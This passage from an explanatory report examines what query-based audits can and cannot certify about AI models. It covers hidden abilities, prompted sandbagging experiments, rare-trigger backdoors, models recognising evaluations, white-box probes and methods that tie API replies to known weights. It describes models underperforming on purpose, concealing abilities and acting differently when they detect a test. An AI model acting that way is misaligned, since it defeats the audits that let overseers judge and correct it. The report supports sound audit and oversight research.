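One verified success is enough to show that a model has an ability, as long as luck can't explain it. If a model writes a proof of a hard theorem and a computer checks it, the model can prove that theorem. A single right answer to a ten-option question is weak evidence, because a random guess is right one time in ten. A hundred failures show only that the prompts, tools and settings used did not produce a success. With the bounds from the previous section, the auditor could certify that this exact procedure rarely succeeds, but a better prompt or further training might still bring out the ability.

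To certify that a model lacks an ability, the auditor has to reject the null hypothesis that the model has it. That hypothesis includes models that have the ability but would fail on every prompt the auditor might send, because the prompts are unsuitable or the model holds back. Such a model can give the same replies as a model without the ability, so a test that certifies inability 80% of the time for the incapable model will also do so 80% of the time for the capable one. If the false-positive rate is at most 5%, the test can certify inability in a model that truly lacks the ability at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the replies and certifying 5% of models at random.

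METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried. METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper limit with these tasks and would need to develop more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment also drew on trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, and it has no known false-positive rate.

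Harder tasks would help only if the model tried to solve them. Mahran (2026) proves this in *What Lies Beyond Perception* for one component of ability, the distinctions a model can draw between inputs. The theorem works like a test of colour vision. Someone who can tell red from green can pretend to be colour-blind by treating them as the same. A colour-blind person can't pretend to see the difference, because two cards that look identical to them must get the same answer. The examiner can therefore certify that someone sees the difference, but can't certify that someone doesn't.

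Mahran concludes that a safety argument based on behaviour alone cannot show that a model lacks an ability without assuming that the model cooperates. The theorem assumes that a model can produce any pattern of answers that its perception allows. Real models may be unable to keep up a consistent imitation, so some concealment may be detectable in practice.

### Scores below chance

Wrong answers can be evidence of knowledge. Neuropsychologists use this to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. The psychologist shows a patient 50 pictures, then presents each one beside a new picture and asks which the patient saw earlier. Patients who remember nothing have to guess, so they get about 25 right. The chance of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is 0.3%. Someone who scores that low has almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and chosen the new ones instead.

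The null hypothesis is that the patient's choices don't depend on which pictures they saw. If the psychologist chooses at random which picture of each pair to show, the false-positive rate is exact.

An auditor can't randomise which answers on a knowledge test are true. Shuffling the options for each question ensures that a model that always picks the same letter scores at chance on average. But a model that has learned a popular misconception will choose the same wrong answer wherever it appears, and may score below chance even if it isn't withholding correct answers. A score significantly below chance therefore certifies that the model's choices depend on the content of the options, but the auditor needs other evidence to conclude that the model could identify the right ones.

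More options per question also make the test weaker. With two options, five wrong answers in a row give a p-value of 1/32. With ten options, the p-value falls below 0.05 only after 29 wrong answers in a row.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the test on three small open models. The models answered 500 ten-option questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics. One instruction was to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

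Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama did get worse, with its economics score falling from 49% to 30%, but it favoured certain positions rather than avoiding right answers. It chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26%, and its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E.

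Some of the models that failed to score below chance had the ability to do so. When Cacioli asked for the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen and Phi scored below 10% in seven of eight cases, though the results were not always significant. Qwen scored 2.4% in economics. The below-chance test can therefore detect a model that identifies the right answer and avoids it, but these models did not do that when Cacioli simply told them to underperform.

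In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli moved each question's answer options to new positions. Llama still chose E about half the time when told to underperform. It got 72% of questions right when E was correct and 4% when A was. However, it kept the same letter on only 37% of individual questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it was following positions.

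An unusual preference for certain answer letters might serve as a warning sign, but nobody knows its false-positive rate. Other stressful or confusing instructions might produce the same preference in a model that is trying to answer correctly. Cacioli also expects this preference to be a less useful sign with more sophisticated models, which may choose wrong answers based on their content.

### Behaviour that tests rarely trigger

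A model may also behave badly only under certain conditions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose customer drives only in a snowy region.

Let ε be the probability that a random test prompt triggers the bad behaviour. As with the failure-free tests in the previous section, the probability that *m* independent prompts all miss it is

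(1 − ε)^m.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and *m* = 1,000, this is about 90%.

Missing the behaviour matters most if it is much more common in use than in tests. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on triggering inputs. Let δ be the share of inputs in use that trigger the bad behaviour, and let L be the extra harm per triggering input, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an auditor who draws test prompts at random, any estimate of the average harm in use has an expected error of at least

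(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for one of the two models.

If no test prompt triggers the behaviour, the auditor gets the same replies from both models and must give both the same estimate. The models' true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so the two errors sum to at least δL and average at least δL/2. Multiplying this average by the probability that no prompt triggers the behaviour gives a lower bound of (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m, which is stronger than Srivastava's bound.

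If a tenth of inputs in use trigger the behaviour and each causes the maximum harm, Srivastava's bound is 2.3 percentage points after 1,000 prompts and about 0.1 points after 30,000. By then the auditor has probably seen the behaviour, but seeing it doesn't show how often inputs in use trigger it.

An auditor who suspects that a certain condition triggers a behaviour can test the model under that condition. In experiments on GPT-2, a small and old language model, *Trust from afar* (2026) found that none of the ordinary sets of prompts revealed a planted behaviour, but a single query did when the testers used knowledge of its trigger. Choosing prompts well can therefore help far more than sending more of them, provided the auditor has some idea of what to test for.

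Srivastava also considers adaptive auditors, who choose each query using the earlier replies. In this construction, a random rule makes each possible input a trigger with probability ε, so replies to some inputs give no clue about which others are triggers. Whatever strategy the auditor uses, *m* queries find a trigger with probability at most *m*ε. The resulting bound on the expected error is

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

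This bound is much weaker because it contains ε instead of δ. The rule is random, so inputs in use also trigger the behaviour with an average probability of only ε. In the example, the bound is about 0.002 percentage points, and an auditor who reported no harm would be off by only 0.01 points on average.

The adaptive bound therefore doesn't show that a behaviour can be rare in an adaptive auditor's tests and common in use. For that to happen, something the auditor doesn't know must connect the inputs in use with the triggers. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava proves that there could be models whose unsafe behaviour no efficient auditor could detect from queries alone.

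Srivastava acknowledges that these worst-case results don't imply that typical models have such hidden conditions. But an auditor can't use replies to test prompts to certify that a model *never* does something, because those replies can't rule out a model that does it only on inputs outside the test.

### When a model recognises a test

A low failure rate in tests may not carry over to real use if the model can tell the two apart. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean that the model changed its behaviour, but an auditor can no longer assume that it didn't.

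A model can distinguish tests from real use only if they differ in some way. If an auditor draws prompts at random from real conversations and sends them exactly as customers would, no model can detect the audit better than chance. If a model does reliably recognize the test, that is a sign that the auditor sampled from a different population, which makes it less plausible that a bound from the test also holds for customers.

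Making tests realistic enough is hardest for agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. An auditor can replay a customer's question about a bank transfer but can't safely repeat the transfer.

### What access to the weights adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that audits should go beyond queries. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Queries also don't let them examine the parts of a system separately. When an API refuses a dangerous request, for example, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. If it was the filter, the model might comply once someone removed it.

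They distinguish several kinds of further access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide a search for failures |
| White-box | The weights and all internal activity | Search for failures more efficiently, study how the model works, train it further |
| De facto white-box | The same operations through an interface that prevents copying | Everything white-box access allows, except taking the weights away |
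| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Check how the developer built the model, and design better tests |

Further training is especially useful for testing ability. If a model fails a task but succeeds after brief training on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already, though the auditor has to judge whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. Cacioli also cites experiments in which adding random noise to a model's weights exposed hidden abilities. If neither method brings out the ability, the case for inability is stronger than it would be with prompts alone, but inability is still not certified, because another method might have worked.

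White-box access can also reveal that a model treats a situation as a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to review transcripts of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An outsider limited to queries could not have measured this. The figure depends on another model's judgment of what the readings mean, and cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

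Srivastava derives a bound for auditors with white-box access who use a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and flags inputs that seem to trigger the bad behaviour. Besides the weights, the auditor needs a random sample of inputs from actual use and must know the probe's sensitivity (the share of triggering inputs it flags) and specificity (the share of other inputs it leaves unflagged). If both rates are 90% and the probe flags 18% of the inputs in use, the previous section's correction for an imperfect grader gives the true share of triggering inputs as (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8, or 10%.

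To estimate the average harm in use to within *r*, with a probability of error of at most η, Srivastava's theorem asks for

(18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

inputs from use and the same number from tests, where γ is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1. With γ = 0.8 and both *r* and η at 0.05, that is about 61,700 of each.

But an auditor who had a random sample of customers' inputs, and could recognise harm in the replies, would not need the weights. The auditor could run the model on 738 of those inputs and average the harm, which would achieve the same accuracy by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. Much of the advantage over an ordinary black-box audit therefore comes from knowing how customers use the model.

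The theorem's proof also contains a mistake. Suppose that 1% of inputs are triggers, and that all of them cause harm and no other input does. With the 90% probe, Srivastava's correction would put the harm rate on triggers at about 9%, although the true rate is 100%. The required sample sizes are therefore unreliable when triggers are rare.

A probe's sensitivity is hard to measure because the auditor needs examples of triggering inputs, which are what the auditor is looking for. Mahran adds that a probe can't prove that a distinction is absent if it gives the same reading for internal states that the model keeps separate. Some information can also stay hidden from an auditor who has all the weights, as the encrypted dataset in the first section showed.

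Anthropic has full access to its own models but still expresses its conclusions about hidden abilities as probabilities. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

### Tying replies to a known model

Auditing a model's weights provides little information about an API that serves different weights. The tests in the earlier section on API identity can't rule out that a provider uses the advertised model only for queries it recognises as an audit. Two technical methods can reduce or remove this risk.

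*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a random seed shared by the provider and the verifier. Software that runs language models commonly picks each token by adding random noise to every candidate token's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the seed and a trusted copy of the model can recreate the noise and predict which token the provider should have picked. In the paper's experiments, over 98% of tokens matched the prediction.

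The rest can differ because a computer's rounding depends on its chips, software and workload. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no random noise, and produced 80 different replies.

The verifier therefore measures how far off each mismatch is. Suppose its totals are 7.31 for "blue", 7.29 for "green" and 3.00 for "seven". If the provider returned "green", the gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 4.31 for "seven" would be much harder to explain. The verifier limits the effect of extreme gaps and averages the gaps over many tokens.

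With 300 tokens, this method distinguished 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). Smaller changes were sometimes harder to detect. For one Qwen model, the effect of raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from the effect of switching between two types of chip.

Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold using replies from set-ups they consider honest, so the false-positive rate is measured rather than proved. Someone also has to fix the seed before the provider generates the reply, or a dishonest provider could search for a seed that fits its reply. The verifier needs the weights too, so for a closed model the developer would have to give a copy to someone customers trust.

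The main advantage over ordinary API tests is that the verifier can check replies long after the provider sent them. If customers keep their replies and seeds, an auditor can check a random sample later. A provider that behaves honestly only towards auditors would risk being caught on any customer request.

A zero-knowledge proof offers a stronger guarantee without revealing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that the reply came from running those weights on the customer's prompt. *Trust from afar* proposes combining such proofs with statistical tests of the API.

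The time these proofs take is still a serious obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes to prove one token from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token reply would take about a month.

Neither method shows that the model is safe. A harmful reply can have a valid proof that it came from the committed weights. If an auditor has already studied those weights, customers can use the proof to confirm that they are getting the model the auditor studied, including any behaviour the auditor missed.

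### How much access does an audit need?

Some safety claims concern events that outsiders can't check by querying a model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely. These include that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, and that no model attempted subversion while the company was using it internally. An outsider would need training records and internal logs to check these two claims. Apollo Research has an interest in the question because it evaluates models itself and wants developers to give embedded evaluators lasting, deep access, but queries can't supply this evidence.

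METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September using API access and some information from Anthropic. For a broader understanding of how far Anthropic has automated AI research, METR refers readers to its later assessment, which drew on "much more internal information".

Developers have reason to limit such access because leaked weights can't be recalled. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for evaluations with deeper access than queries provide, and discuss safeguards for the evaluators and the developer's confidential data. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors work with the weights without copying them, secure research sites, and legal agreements like those that auditors in other industries sign.

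Deeper access can also make an auditor more dependent on the developer, who decides whether to grant it. METR discloses that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the September evaluation, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. Anyone who can buy API access can test the model without special permission, unless the terms of service forbid it.

In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and it fails for questions about training data or hidden abilities.

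Cen and Alur make a more defensible case for queries. They consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, but leave open when an auditor needs more access. Queries work on models of any internal design and provide direct evidence of how the system behaves.

Evidence from queries covers the whole service, including filters, system prompts and software that a copy of the weights would not contain. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor could have seen the problem by sending ordinary prompts to the API, but not by examining the weights alone.
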